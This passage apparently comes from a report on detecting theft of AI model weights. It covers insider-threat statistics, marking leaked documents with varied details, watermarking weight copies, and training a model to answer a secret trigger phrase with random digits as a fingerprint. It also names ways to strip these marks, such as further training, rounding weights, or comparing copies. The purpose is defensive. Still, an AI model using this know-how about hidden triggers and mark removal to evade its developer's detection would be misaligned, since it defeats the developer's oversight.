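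Colleagues could fill part of this gap. In 85% of the banking incidents, somebody besides the insider knew at least part of the plan. Most of these people took part or stood to gain, so they were unlikely to report it. But co-workers knew in 22% of the incidents, and in 31% there was some sign that the planning was noticeable, such as an attempt to get a former co-worker's help. Randazzo and colleagues suggest giving employees one place to report suspicious behavior, such as requests for passwords or attempts to get around safeguards.

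### Planting information in weights

A developer can also plant information whose reappearance would reveal a leak, as Fawcett did with her diagnosis. This is easiest with documents. Suppose eight teams receive the same confidential plan, and the developer varies three harmless details in it, each in two versions. That makes $2^3 = 8$ combinations, one for each team. If a reporter or a rival repeats all three details, the developer knows which team's copy leaked. The details have to be harmless because honest staff will also rely on them, and a false deadline, for example, could do more damage than the leak.

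The same method works for copies of the weights. With $k$ tiny changes, each in two versions, a developer can give $2^k$ copies distinct marks, so ten changes are enough for 1,024 people or jobs. But the developer needs the stolen file to read the mark, and it may only ever see a website whose answers resemble its model's. Rounding the weights to shrink the file may also erase the changes, and two thieves who compare their copies can see where they differ.

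A developer can check for a stolen model without seeing its weight file if the model carries a mark that shows up in its answers. The developer trains the model to answer one meaningless phrase with a particular string of six random digits, tells almost nobody, and later types the phrase into any service it suspects of running the stolen model. An unrelated model would give the right digits by luck about once in a million tries. A thief might remove the reply by training the model further, and the phrase is hard to keep secret from potential thieves who help train the model.

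Fawcett's test produced a result within days because the buyer wanted to print what it had bought. A criminal who sells access to a stolen model would expose it in the same way. An intelligence service that runs the model on its own computers would never give the developer a chance to type the phrase.

If a marked copy turns up, the mark identifies the copy and the log lists who opened it. Together they leave the developer with twelve names to investigate instead of a whole company. This is roughly the position the hospitals around Vancouver were in two days after the attack, except that the weights have already leaked.
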